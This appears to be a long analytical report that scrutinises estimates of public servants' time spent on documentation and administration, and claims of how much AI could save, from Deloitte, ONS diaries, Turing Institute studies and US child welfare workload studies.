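Deloitte calculates percentage reductions by dividing the change in time by the average of the old and new times, rather than by the old time alone. If a two-hour task falls to one hour, the change is one hour and the average is an hour and a half, so the reduction is 67 percent instead of the usual 50. On this scale, a 100 percent reduction means that a task takes a third of its former time, and a 200 percent reduction means that it takes no time.

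The 200 percent comes from a US Army laboratory that tests electronic circuits on silicon wafers for military radios. An intern might once have tested a tenth of a wafer in three months, whereas an automated probe could test a whole one in two weeks. Viechnicki and Eggers describe this as 60 times faster, which is a reduction of 193 percent on their scale, or about 98 percent in the ordinary sense. The result is impressive, but the probe repeats the same electrical test, so it is very little evidence of how much time a benefits office could save on its case notes.

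Dividing by importance makes the assumption less extreme. For a task with an importance of 4, the 200 percent becomes 50, which is an ordinary reduction of 40 percent. Viechnicki and Eggers do not say whether they converted the figures to ordinary reductions before subtracting hours. If they subtracted 50 percent, they overstated the saving. They also describe the importance scale as running from one to six, while O*NET's stops at five.

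The reason for dividing by importance is weak. Viechnicki and Eggers compared O*NET surveys from between 2003 and 2016 and found that workers had come to spend less time on unimportant tasks and more on important ones. The correlation between a task's importance and the change in time spent on it was 0.09. With more than 13,000 tasks, that is statistically significant, but it accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. They also calculated time from how often workers did each task, so a task done just as often but twice as fast would have shown no change.

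The simulation's result depends mostly on the reduction assumed at the start, so it also provides little independent evidence about what AI can save. Doubling the assumed reduction from 100 to 200 percent nearly doubles the federal result, from 14.63 to 27.86 percent. The assumption for the highest scenario came from the wafers.

In the body of their study, Viechnicki and Eggers called the highest scenario a "ceiling" and the middle one, with savings of 13 to 15 percent, realistic. They were less careful in the introduction, which says that AI could free 30 percent of staff time with "adequate" investment and support. Most people who repeat the figure probably took it from there.

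The estimates in hours also changed between publications. The study gives a federal range of 96.7 million to 1.2 billion hours a year, while Federal News Network's *How automation could free up millions of hours of federal employee time* reports another Deloitte analysis with a range of 266 million to 1.1 billion. The upper ends are similar, but the lower end of the second range is nearly three times as high, which matters to anyone using the low scenario as a cautious minimum.

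### A forecast from before generative AI

Deloitte published its study more than five years before ChatGPT. Its middle scenario was based on robotic process automation, which is software that follows fixed rules, for example to copy figures from one system into another. Such software cannot turn half an hour of conversation into a case note. When Deloitte scored O*NET tasks again in 2024, it judged generative AI suitable for preparing speeches, summarising laws and writing reports, and noted that nearly all such creative work had previously required people.

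The rule that sets some savings to zero is an even bigger problem when applying the 2017 forecast to today's tools. O*NET does not record which skills each task needs, so Viechnicki and Eggers applied the rule to whole occupations. If a job requires social intelligence, the simulation assigns no saving to any of its tasks, even filling in forms. Probation officers, social workers and nurses presumably fall into this group. If so, Deloitte's 30 percent includes almost nothing for the frontline paperwork that governments now hope AI will reduce.

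The same three skills also produced a strange ranking of federal jobs, in which looking after a cemetery is easier to automate than transcribing data. Language models have made that ranking look worse, since they can process text but cannot maintain a cemetery's grounds. The 2017 forecast may be too low for people who mainly write and too high for people who mainly work outdoors. Neither its 2 percent nor its 30 percent figure can serve as a limit on what generative AI might save.

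The forecast period of five to seven years from 2017 also ended between 2022 and 2024, so the forecast was already expiring when Bright and colleagues cited the study.

### What the 10 percent can still support

The 10 percent does not depend on the wafers or on any forecast about AI, so most of the criticism of the 30 percent does not apply to it. It supports the modest claim that documentation is a regular part of many US government occupations, and that people do it often enough for it to rank first among the 37 broad activities into which O*NET groups tasks. Even if the hours are wrong, a task that so many workers report doing frequently is a sensible place to look for savings.

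The 10 percent estimate for documentation does not show that these workers spend four hours of a 40-hour week on records, let alone that British civil servants do. Deloitte counted administrative activities, processing information and communicating with colleagues separately from documentation, and some of that time goes on email, forms and minutes. The full administrative share could therefore be well above 10 percent even if the documentation estimate were exactly right. But adding the other categories would not give a reliable total, because they also include work that isn't paperwork, such as talking to a colleague about a difficult case.

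*Readying federal CFOs to unleash AI for cost recovery and operational efficiency*, a later Deloitte report, describes a 2024 analysis of O*NET and federal employment data. The report again lists documenting and recording information among the most time-consuming federal tasks, along with handling objects and getting information, but gives no percentage for any of them. A separate Deloitte report on government productivity still relies on the older analysis when it calls documentation one of government employees' biggest activities.

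The 2024 analysis therefore neither confirms the 10 percent figure nor replaces it. Even a new percentage would have been limited evidence, because O*NET still does not collect workers' reports of how long their tasks take. A better estimate has to come from workers' records of their time or researchers' measurements of it, preferably in the service where the tool will be used.

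## What surveys, diaries and workload studies say about paperwork time

Some researchers have used surveys, time diaries and workload studies to ask public servants how much time they spend on paperwork. Their estimates range from 2.5 percent of working hours to "close to 80 per cent". Some of the gap reflects differences between jobs, since a probation officer writes far more case notes than a chemistry teacher. But a good part of it comes from what each researcher counted as paperwork and whose hours they included in the average.

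### Estimates from memory

Bright and colleagues, who gave the 30 percent figure for civil servants, also ran their own survey of other public servants. In November 2023 they asked 938 people in British public services to estimate, on a slider from 0 to 100, what percentage of a typical week they spent on "bureaucracy and administration". The average among NHS staff was almost 50 percent.

Respondents read a short definition of each type of AI before answering questions about it, but the published procedure has no such definition for bureaucracy, so they had to decide for themselves what it covered. One nurse might count every patient note, while another might count only the forms that seem pointless. The word also has negative connotations, so people may leave out records they value and include meetings they resent. The slider came near the end of a questionnaire about AI, just before a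 question on whether AI could reduce this time, which may have led people to think of everything they would like to hand over.

The NHS average is hard to interpret because the respondents came from Prolific, a paid survey platform, and Bright and colleagues did not know their jobs. As they point out, someone who works in a school might be in IT or human resources. The NHS group could likewise include payroll clerks and medical secretaries, for whom 100 percent may be an accurate answer, and an average that combines them with nurses does not describe either group. The sample of 228 NHS respondents was large enough. Even if half of them had answered 0 and the other half 100, the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about 6.5 percentage points either way.

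In its *80-20 Campaign final report 2018*, the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) said social workers spend "close to 80 per cent" of their time on administration and only 20 percent in direct contact with children and families. Its survey gives a lower figure. BASW reports that 350 members worked an average of 45 hours a week, with 29 hours (64 percent) spent on a computer or doing paperwork and 11 hours face to face with children, parents and carers. The 80 percent may come from counting all the other 34 hours, or 76 percent of the week, as administration. That would include telephone calls with families, which BASW asked about separately, and time spent driving to see them.

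Even the 64 percent isn't a measure of documentation, because a social worker at a computer may be reading a child's history, looking for a foster placement or typing up a visit, and only the last is plainly record-keeping. BASW did not sort the answers by job or employer, and it accepted replies from agency and independent workers as well as council staff. Members who felt overloaded with paperwork had the most reason to reply. BASW used the results in its *80-20 Campaign*, which ran from 2017 to 2025 and sought more time for work with families.

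Even honest respondents with a clear definition may misremember how long they spent on paperwork. Seymour, Malapit and Quisumbing (2020), in *Measuring Time Use in Developing Country Agriculture*, compared direct questions about time with time diaries among farm households in Bangladesh and Uganda and found that accurate recall may depend on how regular and memorable an activity is. Farming is very different from writing case notes, but an officer who writes ten notes in ten short gaps between appointments would have trouble adding up the time, while three hours spent on a court report on a Sunday evening are easy to remember. Respondents could therefore either underestimate or overestimate their paperwork time.

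A study in Connecticut comes closer to testing this on public servants. *Research Summary* (Chen, 2019), a review of workload research for child welfare directors, describes how 30 social workers logged their activities in 15-minute intervals every working day for a month in 2016. The logged hours differed from the estimated ones, most for driving clients, meeting parents and writing case plans. The logs had faults too, because the social workers multitasked far more often than they recorded.

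They also worked a lot of overtime, some of it unpaid. The logs totalled 34.3 hours more than the 184 regular hours in a 23-day month. Including overtime can change the percentage of time spent on paperwork. Suppose a social worker spends 10 hours of a 37-hour week on records, or 27 percent, and then writes for another five hours at home. With the extra time, the share is 15 hours out of 42, or 36 percent. When a survey asks about "your working week", each respondent has to decide whether to include overtime.

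### What 2 hours 42 minutes a day means

Diaries avoid most of the memory problem, since people only have to account for one day at a time. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran a pilot time use survey of public sector workers in Great Britain between 2 and 12 February 2024. It asked each participant to choose two days they worked from the eight it offered. Participants recorded all 24 hours of each day online, entering a main activity for every ten-minute period and up to five secondary activities in five-minute periods. Of the 4,774 people approached, 1,915 took part and completed 3,005 usable diaries.

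The participants had either answered another ONS survey in the past year or volunteered through their employer. ONS weighted the diaries to match the public sector workforce by age, sex, region, type of service and pay. The sample is therefore much better than one from a paid survey platform, but weighting cannot correct for everything. For example, people with the heaviest workloads may be the least willing to keep a diary.

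ONS found that people who recorded doing records management as a main activity spent an average of 2 hours 42 minutes a day on it, more than a third of a working day. The average across everyone surveyed would be lower, because this figure leaves out people who did no records management that day. It also includes professional records managers, who may do little else.

Average time spent on an activity can be much higher among the people who did it than across all staff. In a hypothetical office of ten people who each work seven and a half hours, three spend 2 hours 42 minutes each on records and the other seven spend none. Records take 36 percent of the day for those three, but 10.8 percent of the office's total time (8 hours 6 minutes out of 75 hours). If the tool is for the whole office, only the 10.8 percent figure can go into the formula for time saved.

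Multiplying by five to get a weekly total of 13 and a half hours would also be a mistake. If a housing officer does all her filing on Friday and it takes five hours, her average for days on which she files is five hours. Multiplying that by five gives 25 hours a week, but she spends only five. ONS warns against adding days up to weeks or years because it did not weight the diaries by working pattern. Someone who works two long days a week and someone who works five short ones each supplied at most two diaries, and the weighting does not adjust for the difference in days worked.

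In *Working time in the public sector*, an article for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge, Nguyen (2025) reports from the same survey that records management took from 2.5 percent of working hours in secondary education to over 15 percent in prisons, probation, courts and tribunals. If the diary days were typical, that would be 55 minutes to about five and a half hours in a 37-hour week.

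These are the most useful British figures for comparing services, but the categories distort both ends of the range. ONS counts registering attendance and "reporting, assessing, or marking pupils' work" as student management, so an evening spent writing end-of-year reports goes into the same category as teaching a class, even though the teacher is producing records. One teacher told ONS interviewers that they had to write a personalised comment to parents whenever a pupil misbehaved, which might mean seven comments a lesson for five lessons a day. A diarist could reasonably enter the time spent on those 35 comments under either heading. The 2.5 percent figure therefore probably understates the total time secondary teachers spend on documentation.

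The figure for prisons, probation and courts may be too high for another reason. The ONS definition of records management covers taking notes, updating case files, filling in forms and entering data, but also "non-offender-facing activities", which could be almost anything a prison officer does away from prisoners. On the other hand, ONS counts writing and reviewing reports as project management, although Nguyen discusses them as records work. If the 15 percent leaves out reports to the court, it understates the time probation officers spend writing. The figure is also an average over several occupations, and a probation officer may well spend more time on records than a prison officer on a landing.

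The ONS puts email in another category, communication, along with telephone calls and ordinary conversation. It counts photocopying and booking travel as general administration, and the paperwork for meetings as part of meetings. Working out how much time office work takes therefore requires adding together parts of several categories. Nguyen's broader estimate is that the processes AI could streamline take up about a fifth of public employees' time.

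Doing two things at once also complicates time diaries. A nurse who types while talking to a patient can record the conversation as the main activity and the notes as a secondary one. ONS advises against adding the two because that would count the same minutes twice, but counting only main activities leaves out the typing. That omission is mostly right when measuring how much time an AI note-taker can save, since the tool doesn't shorten the appointment.

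The diaries also offer a rough check on the estimate from the NHS staff who said bureaucracy took half their time. Workers who assessed, treated or cared for patients as a main activity spent more than six hours doing so on the day they recorded. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than two hours for everything else, so 50 percent looks high for clinical staff on ordinary hours. In a 12-hour shift, it leaves almost six hours, which makes 50 percent just about possible. ONS did not adjust its averages for the length of the working day, so the diaries cannot confirm or rule out the estimate.

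One person ONS interviewed said, "We don't nurse anymore, we just input stuff into a computer." The quote is good evidence of how the work feels, but it can't be literally true of the hours of most people who treat patients. The same feeling probably influences where people set a survey slider.

### Child protection and the 37.5 percent

The figure most like the claims made for AI comes from child welfare in Colorado, where staff spent 37.5 percent of their time on paperwork and 9 percent with "actual patients and families". StateTech's *4 Ways AI Is Emerging to Save Government Billions in Hours* (2017) took it from Deloitte's study of AI in government, which quoted it and also put documentation at 10 percent of government working time on average. The Colorado figure is almost four times as high, but it covers one group of frontline workers and does not measure the same thing, so both could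 be right.

The Colorado General Assembly lists the original *Colorado Child Welfare Workload Study* as released in August 2014. According to Chen, about 1,300 workers in 54 counties recorded their time for four weeks that February, dividing it among 11 services, 15 categories of task and 69 smaller tasks. The largest category, at 38 percent, was "documentation and administration". It included entries in Trails, the state's case management system, but also human resources tasks and general office work, and some of it was unrelated to any particular case. Only part of this category can fairly be called paperwork, and a tool that drafts case notes wouldn't help with tasks such as booking leave or ordering a new phone.

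The 38 percent figure for documentation may not be for caseworkers alone. Chen reports that caseworkers spent 68 percent of their time on cases, while participants as a whole spent 36 percent on "case support" (work not tied to a particular case, such as staff meetings and training). The two figures total more than 100 percent, presumably because the second includes supervisors, who do less casework. If the documentation figure also includes supervisors, the share for caseworkers alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

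The 9 percent for time with families is low compared with other American research. Chen cites a figure from the Children's Bureau, the federal child welfare agency, that puts client contact at 20 to 35 percent of working time. That range includes conversations with other people who know the family, such as teachers or doctors, so some of the difference may again come from definitions. Chen also cites a 2003 US Government Accountability Office finding that some child welfare workers spent 50 to 80 percent of their time on administrative tasks. These workers had up to twice the recommended number of cases, so their hours don't represent the average.

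Workload studies are usually better than surveys at describing what people do, since workers report tasks as they go or soon afterwards. But agencies often commission them to justify a request for money or staff. In Colorado, a 2014 study concluded that participating counties needed 574 more caseworkers. ICF's *Workload Study of Colorado County Child Welfare Staff* (2022) put the figure at about 84 for the whole state. ICF compared its recommendations with the number of posts counties had authorised by then, and staffing may have changed in the eight years between the studies. It also used a different method, based on surveys of caseloads and of how long staff thought cases took. The drop from 574 to 84 still suggests that such totals depend heavily on what researchers assume good work requires.

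ICF also proposed 132 more case aides, well above the number of extra caseworkers it proposed. Caseworkers and supervisors had told ICF that aides made them more efficient by taking on data entry and other support. According to Chen, consultants in Alaska calculated in 2012 that moving administrative tasks to support staff would free 13 to 15 hours a month for each caseworker, around 8 or 9 percent of full-time hours. Alaska's child welfare agency objected that the consultants had not properly analysed data entry, the task it most wanted to move. Still, an estimate of the administrative time that someone else could take over may be closer to what AI could take over than an estimate of all administrative time.

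### How one set of data gives four answers

The North Carolina Division of Social Services' *Child Welfare Workload Study* (2023) has enough detail to show what happens when the definition changes. Public Consulting Group, which carried it out, used two methods. It emailed staff at random moments between 12 June and 28 July 2023, and they replied with what they were doing when the email arrived. If 18 percent of the replies mention administration, administration takes about 18 percent of staff time. Staff also logged every task they did on a sample of cases for six to eight weeks, so the firm could work out how long each kind of case took.

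In the random-moment sample, caseworkers spent 65.1 percent of their time on particular cases and 17.7 percent on general administration. The rest went on training and non-work time. In the logs, assessing a report of abuse or neglect took 16.8 hours a month, of which 3.18 hours (19 percent) went on entering information in the system or writing up the case in a Word document. The share was 18 percent for services to families at home and 15 percent for foster care.

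These are shares of casework, which takes up 65.1 percent of all working time. Recording would therefore take about 12 percent of the month for a caseworker who handled only assessments and about 10 percent for one who handled only foster care.

Recording alone is a narrow definition of documentation, however. An assessment also includes a standard safety assessment, a family risk assessment and the formal findings, which together take another hour and a half and require writing as well as judgement. The next table combines the figures in different ways for a caseworker who works only on assessments.

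| What counts as paperwork | Share of all working time |
|---|---|
| Recording case information | 12% |
| Recording, plus the three standard assessments and findings | 18% |
| Recording, plus general administration | 30% |
| All of these | 36% |

The caseworker does the same job in every row, so both 12 percent and 36 percent are accurate, and someone who wanted to show that paperwork was a modest problem could quote the first while someone selling software quoted the second. The last row is close to Colorado's 38 percent, which suggests that the two states differ less than their headline figures do.

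The third row comes to 30 percent, the same figure that Bright and colleagues gave for the average civil servant. Deloitte consultants in Indiana, who spent seven weeks in 2015 on a time study, field observation and case reviews, also found that administrative tasks took roughly 30 percent of a child welfare case manager's time. For child protection staff, 30 percent is a reasonable estimate of documentation and administration together, but civil servants in policy teams may spend a different share.

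North Carolina's figures also have weaknesses. Caseworkers answered only 54 percent of the emails, and they were probably less likely to reply while driving or visiting a family than while at a desk. That would make desk work look more common than it is. For the logs, staff recorded time on only 1,655 of the 3,121 sampled cases, and the consultants excluded the rest. In calculating totals for each type of case, the consultants also assumed that staff complete every task the rules require, so the percentages describe properly handled cases, which may differ from what hurried caseworkers do.

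A study that avoided all of these problems would create a good deal of paperwork. Public Consulting Group had staff log only a sample of cases to limit the burden, and it recommended that North Carolina stop using the "day sheets" on which caseworkers account for their time and use emails sent at random instead.

### Which figure fits which workers

The main results are set out below, with North Carolina's percentages calculated from its case hours as above.

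| Source | Method | What it counts | Whose time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and colleagues | Recall, on a slider | "Bureaucracy and administration", undefined | NHS staff in any job | Almost 50% |
| BASW | Recall, in hours a week | Computer use or paperwork | BASW members | 64% |
| ONS | Diary | Records management as a main activity | Only those who did it that day | 2 hours 42 minutes a day |
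| Nguyen | The same diaries | Records management | Workers in each public service | 2.5% to over 15% |
| Chen, on Colorado | Four-week time log | Documentation, human resources and office tasks | Child welfare workers | 38% |
| North Carolina Division of Social Services | Case logs and random moments | Recording case information | Child welfare caseworkers | 10% to 12% |
| North Carolina Division of Social Services | Case logs and random moments | Recording, plus general administration | Child welfare caseworkers | 28% to 30% |

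Which figure to use depends on the tool as well as the worker. A note-taker drafts records of conversations, so the narrow definition is the better starting point. For American child protection caseworkers, that is 10 to 12 percent of working time, or up to 18 percent if the tool also drafts assessments. For a general office assistant that helps with email, forms and meetings, 30 to 38 percent is a reasonable starting point, although some tasks in that total, such as ordering equipment, involve little writing.

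The diaries suggest that British frontline workers as a whole spend about 2.5 to 15 percent of their working time on records management. Secondary teachers probably spend more than 2.5 percent on documentation, because ONS counts their reports and registers under other categories. For probation officers, 15 percent is a cautious starting point. If a note-taker handled 60 percent of their documentation and cut the time spent on that portion by 40 percent, it would save about an hour and 20 minutes of a 37-hour week, by the earlier formula. The saving would be twice as large if documentation took 30 percent of their time.

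BASW's 64 percent may be a fair estimate of the share of time its members spend at a computer, but it is too broad to use as the share they spend on documentation. The NHS figure of almost 50 percent is weaker still, since nobody knows what the respondents included or what jobs they did. Both figures could justify a proper time study of the staff concerned, but they should not be used in a business case as the number of hours a tool could work on.

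There is least evidence about office-based civil servants, the group to which Bright and colleagues applied the 30 percent figure. The only average meant for them is Deloitte's 10 percent for American government, which relies on a flawed conversion from frequency to hours. Office-based civil servants may well do more email and drafting than caseworkers, and perhaps keep fewer formal records. Before buying 20,000 licences, a department could check by asking a few hundred of its staff to keep a diary for a fortnight, with separate entries for records, email, reports and meetings.

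## Estimates of how much public work AI could support

To estimate how much time AI could save, a department needs to know both how long its staff spend on tasks such as records and email and how much of that work AI could help with. For the second question, British ministers have relied on exposure estimates, in which researchers score tasks by whether AI could support them. These estimates can cover a whole government at once because nobody has to use the tool, but for the same reason they include no observed savings.

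### How researchers score a task

Researchers break a job into tasks, score each one and add up the scores, usually giving more weight to tasks that take longer. The scoring rule determines how the total relates to time saved. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) counts a task as exposed if a language model would cut the time it takes with existing tools by at least 25 percent. Suppose a case note takes 20 minutes and AI cuts it to 15. All 20 minutes count as exposed, although the officer saves only five. If AI saved exactly 25 percent of the time on every exposed task, a job that was 40 percent exposed would take 10 percent less time.

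Estimates also depend on which list of tasks is used. *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by analysts at the Government Digital Service, used a language model to score the tasks in two standard descriptions of an economist's job. The average was 0.74 out of 1 for the 12 tasks in an international classification of jobs, and 0.65 for the 13 core tasks in O*NET. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the threshold for calling a job automatable, so a government could class its economists as replaceable or not depending on which list it picked.

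### The 41 percent

The Alan Turing Institute's *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated that public sector workers in Great Britain spend about 41 percent of their time on activities that generative AI could support. The hours came from Office for National Statistics time diaries, whereas Deloitte had to estimate hours from how often people did a task.

Werner's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (2025) says the researchers scored each of 91 activities from 0 to 1, taking into account how complex it was, how much it involved dealing with people and how much a mistake would matter. They adapted their scoring guide from one that Eloundou and colleagues devised for the wider labour market, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*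 (2025).

If someone spends an hour on email and email scores 0.7, researchers could count either the whole hour or only 42 minutes as time AI could support. The wording of the main finding suggests the whole hour, but the figures published for single activities, such as "up to 75%" of lesson planning, suggest the 42 minutes. Either way, the score is a judgement about how suitable email is for AI, not an estimate of how much time AI would save.

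The share was highest in education, at 49 percent, and lowest in healthcare, at 33 percent. It was 38 percent for frontline workers and 46 percent for other staff. The 41 percent appears to cover more than paperwork, because education ranks highest even though records management took up only 2.5 percent of working hours in secondary schools in the same diaries. Education's share is probably so high because teachers spend a lot of time preparing lessons.

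The 41 percent therefore covers far more than documentation. The formula for time saved needs the share of documentation done with the tool. The 41 percent can't be used for this, because it is a share of all working time and estimates how much work staff could do with AI, not how much they do with it. The estimate also depends heavily on judgement. Nguyen's estimate from the same diaries is about a fifth of working time, roughly half the Turing figure.

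Civil Service World's *Which tasks do public servants spend too long on?* reports that the diarists considered 23 percent of the time they spent on organising meetings and meeting administration excessive, and more than 20 percent of the time they spent on meetings unimportant. An exposure score doesn't include these opinions, so writing the minutes of a meeting the diarist thought unimportant still counts as work AI could support.

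Onslow and colleagues urge caution in using AI where a decision may affect someone's liberty or wellbeing, and where staff handle sensitive information. Both conditions apply to a probation officer's notes, which can affect a recall to prison. The 38 percent therefore includes some frontline time spent on work where the researchers themselves advise caution.

The national review that commissioned the diaries set a much stricter test for one kind of administrative task it wanted to study. Another member of staff or an automated process had to be able to do the task "legally, accurately and exclusively", without harm to the service. Drafting a probation note could easily get a high exposure score, but it would fail this test because the officer still has to add to the AI's draft anything the microphone did not pick up.

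### From "supported" to "saved"

The UK government announced the 41 percent estimate on 2 June 2025, together with the 26-minute result of its Copilot trial. Its press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, changed "approximately 41%" of time to "up to 41% of tasks". Shares of time and tasks can differ because ten quick tasks may take less time than one long one. A summary at the top rounded the figure up to "half of office work".

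Officials then wrote that teachers spend nearly 100 minutes a day on lesson planning and that AI could support up to 75 percent of it. They also wrote that civil servants spend around 30 minutes a day on email and that AI "could cut this effort by over 70%". The second claim, unlike the first, is about time saved, but the Turing researchers had not timed anyone writing email with AI. Most likely, email had an exposure score of just over 0.7 and somebody read it as a time saving.

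Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* repeated the sentence about email word for word. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* dropped the word "could" and attributed to the institute the claim that civil servants who use AI for first drafts reduce this time by 70 percent. It also gives the 30 minutes as an average for public sector workers, not just civil servants.

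To save 70 percent of 30 minutes, or 21 minutes, a civil servant would have to use AI for every email and spend no time on prompting or checking. In the next table, a hypothetical official handles ten emails a day at three minutes each, and AI cuts the writing time by 70 percent, or 2.1 minutes per email, before any prompting and checking.

| Emails drafted with AI | Prompting and checking, per email | Time saved per day |
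|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | None | 21 minutes |
| 10 of 10 | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| 5 of 10 | None | 10.5 minutes |
| 5 of 10 | 1 minute | 5.5 minutes |
| 5 of 10 | 2.5 minutes | 2 minutes lost |

Two modest assumptions, that checking takes one minute and that staff use AI for half their emails, together remove about three quarters of the saving. The table also counts all three minutes as writing, which is generous because some of that time goes on reading the email, deciding what to answer, or finding a fact the reply needs.

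Many emails are routine and need little oversight, as Computer Weekly reports, but routine emails are often short. An official who types "Tuesday is fine" would gain almost nothing from an AI draft. A long reply to an angry complainant takes time to write, but a draft of it would need careful checking. AI would probably help most with long replies that vary little, such as explanations of how to appeal against a decision.

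Civil servants also use AI for a narrower range of tasks than exposure scores suggest it could support. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* cites a survey of more than 2,000 civil service managers by the FDA union. Nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those described using it only for basic administration, such as managing meetings and help with communication. These tasks score highly in exposure estimates, so the estimates may be right about where AI is useful but far too high as forecasts of how much staff will use it.

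For lesson planning, the officials' claim of 75 percent means AI could support up to 75 of the 100 minutes. If it cut those 75 minutes by a quarter, the teacher would get back about 19 minutes a day. A reader of the press release could easily have expected 75 minutes, though 19 would still be well worth having.

The Turing researchers made more modest claims. Youmna Hashem, who co-wrote the report, told Computer Weekly that AI could "meaningfully transform" how staff spend their time if the government introduced it effectively and trained them. According to Werner, the report did not assess costs. The institute was also working with the Department for Transport on two tools whose effects it could measure, a chatbot for staff questions about recruitment and a program that finds documents for policy briefings. It makes sense to use an exposure estimate to choose what to test, and then to test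 it.

### What 84 percent of transactions means

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Turing study, examined services instead of staff. It listed 377 online services that British central government offers, such as passports and visas, and estimated that they handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The researchers then excluded services that only give information. The remaining 201 services, in which officials have to decide something, handle 143 million transactions a year.

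For each of the 201 services, a researcher read the web page, worked through the application and inferred what government would have to do to complete it. The researcher then chose matching tasks, an average of about seven per service, from a standard international list of 193. Straub and colleagues classed each task as routine or non-routine and called a service highly automatable if at least three quarters of its tasks were routine. 149 services met this threshold, and they handled 84 percent of the transactions.

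The 84 percent is a share of transactions, not of staff time or tasks. A service's transactions can all count as highly automatable even if people still do most of the work. For example, a licence application might involve six routine tasks that take two minutes each and two tasks that need judgement and take 24 minutes each. The service would score 0.75 and all its transactions would count as highly automatable, but only 12 minutes of each hour of work would be routine. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every task as taking the same time because they had no data on how long each one took.

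They also say that they could not measure how much government had already automated. This matters because one of the tasks they assigned most often was filing completed documents on a computer disk, which an online application system may well do by itself. Some of the services rated most automatable may score so highly because computers already run them.

The transaction counts also vary in quality. The researchers found figures for 118 services, mostly from a government database that stopped in 2017, and estimated the rest from visits to web pages. They point out that only 99 million of the 965 million transactions are estimates, so errors hardly affect the total, but most of that total is vehicle tax checks. If many of the estimated transactions belong to services that involve decisions, they could make up a large part of the 143 million transactions in those services.

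Straub and colleagues then estimated how much time AI could save without automating any service completely. If AI saved one minute on each of the roughly 120 million highly automatable transactions, it would save 2 million hours a year, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. The arithmetic is correct, but the one-minute saving is an assumption. Staff can only save a minute on a transaction that takes them at least that long, so the saving is impossible for a licence renewal that software already processes. For a benefit claim that takes hours, one minute is a very cautious guess.

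Even if the one-minute figure is right, 1,200 years of work is only about 0.24 percent of the work of a civil service of 500,000 people, or about five minutes a week each. Divided among just the 75,500 junior operational staff in the organisations concerned, it would be about 35 minutes a week each. The researchers call that staff count rough. The study leaves out councils, the health service and the maintenance of existing claims, so the full number of transactions is certainly much larger.

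Computer Weekly's *Turing Institute* replaced "highly automatable" with "easily automated". But Jonathan Bright, one of the researchers, said in the same article that accurate and responsible automation would take a lot of work. He estimated that cutting one minute per transaction would save "hundreds of thousands of hours", well below the paper's 2 million. In Futurescot's *Public acceptance paves way for the digital revolution*, he said AI could assist with repetitive work or "perhaps to some extent" replace it.

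The 84 percent is also not really an estimate of generative AI's potential. The idea that computers take over routine tasks comes from research in 2003, when software had to follow explicit rules. Language models can help with work that has no such rules, so the researchers separately rated 20 services with few routine tasks. They judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one, the register of landlords exempt from energy efficiency standards.

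### Routine work by grade and the £45 billion

The UK technology department made its own estimates of how much time civil servants spend on routine tasks. POLITICO journalists obtained them through freedom of information requests, and Government Transformation reported them in *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

| Grade, most junior first | Time on routine tasks |
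|---|---|
| Administrative assistant | 62% |
| Executive officer | 48% |
| Higher executive officer | 23% |
| Senior executive officer | 43% |
| Senior civil service | 0% |

The order is odd, because senior executive officers outrank higher executive officers and yet apparently do almost twice as much routine work. Horton (2025), in *All civil servants to get AI training*, gives the same figures, also from POLITICO. Someone may have swapped the figures for the two grades, since switching them back would make the shares fall steadily with rank. The department had not published its method at the time, so outsiders could not check the figures. The zero for the most senior staff is also hard to believe, since they probably handle at least some routine email.

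Government Transformation connects these estimates to the £45 billion a year that the government hopes to save. Officials divide that sum into £36 billion from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving them to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

Savings in civil servants' time could supply only part of the £36 billion, because Ledingham and colleagues put the civil service's whole salary bill at about £20 billion. Most of the saving would have to come from the rest of the public sector, such as hospitals, schools and councils, or from spending on things other than pay.

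Their study also details how such estimates work, though the figures POLITICO obtained may come from a different model. They used a language model to extract 1.5 million tasks from 193,497 civil service job adverts and score each for exposure. They had no records of working time, so they assumed that tasks higher up an advert take longer, with each taking three quarters as long as the one before. They also assumed that any task scoring 0.7 or more would disappear.

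One of their examples is a job with six tasks, including "managing and processing visit visa applications", which scores 0.8, and printing documents, which scores 0.9. Under their assumptions, these two tasks take up 53 percent of the job. Their model counts all that time as saved, worth £20,500 of a £38,680 salary. But a score of 0.8 means that a language model rated the task as highly exposed. Someone would presumably still have to look at the applications the software could not settle.

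Ledingham and colleagues estimate that AI could free 5.2 million hours a week across the civil service in jobs that would continue, or more than 13 hours for each full-time post affected. They value this time at £5.2 billion a year. Abolishing about 34,000 posts in which tasks exposed to AI fill at least 80 percent of the time would save another £1.1 billion, the only part of the total that would directly lower the pay bill. Lowering the cut-off score for an exposed task from 0.7 to 0.5 nearly doubles the estimate of hours freed, to 9.6 million a week.

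The researchers acknowledge that employers write job adverts to attract applicants and may leave out dull work, so the method could understate the administration that AI could take over. They found the same broad pattern as the department's earlier figures, with more exposure in junior jobs. Among the jobs that would continue, AI would free a median of 48 percent of time in the lowest-paid tenth and 21 percent in the highest-paid tenth.

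In another test, Ledingham and colleagues used the language model to generate new tasks for jobs after automation. The share of time spent on risk management rose from 9 percent to over 21 percent, partly because the new tasks included verifying AI output and overseeing its use. They think this exaggerates the extra work, since a central team could do some of it for everyone. However, the £5.2 billion figure includes no deduction for this extra work.

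### What NHS staff expected

In the 2023 survey by Bright and colleagues, NHS staff estimated that they spent almost half their time on bureaucracy and that AI could reduce this to about 30 percent. That would save about one day in a five-day week, which the researchers suggested might strengthen the case for a four-day week.

NHS staff know their own paperwork better than a researcher reading a list of activities. But most people in the survey were not using generative AI, so many were predicting the effects of a tool they had never tried at work. The saving also depends on the starting figure of 50 percent, which is doubtful. A fall from 50 to 30 percent would cut bureaucracy by two fifths. If bureaucracy takes a quarter of their time instead, the same cut would save half a day a week.
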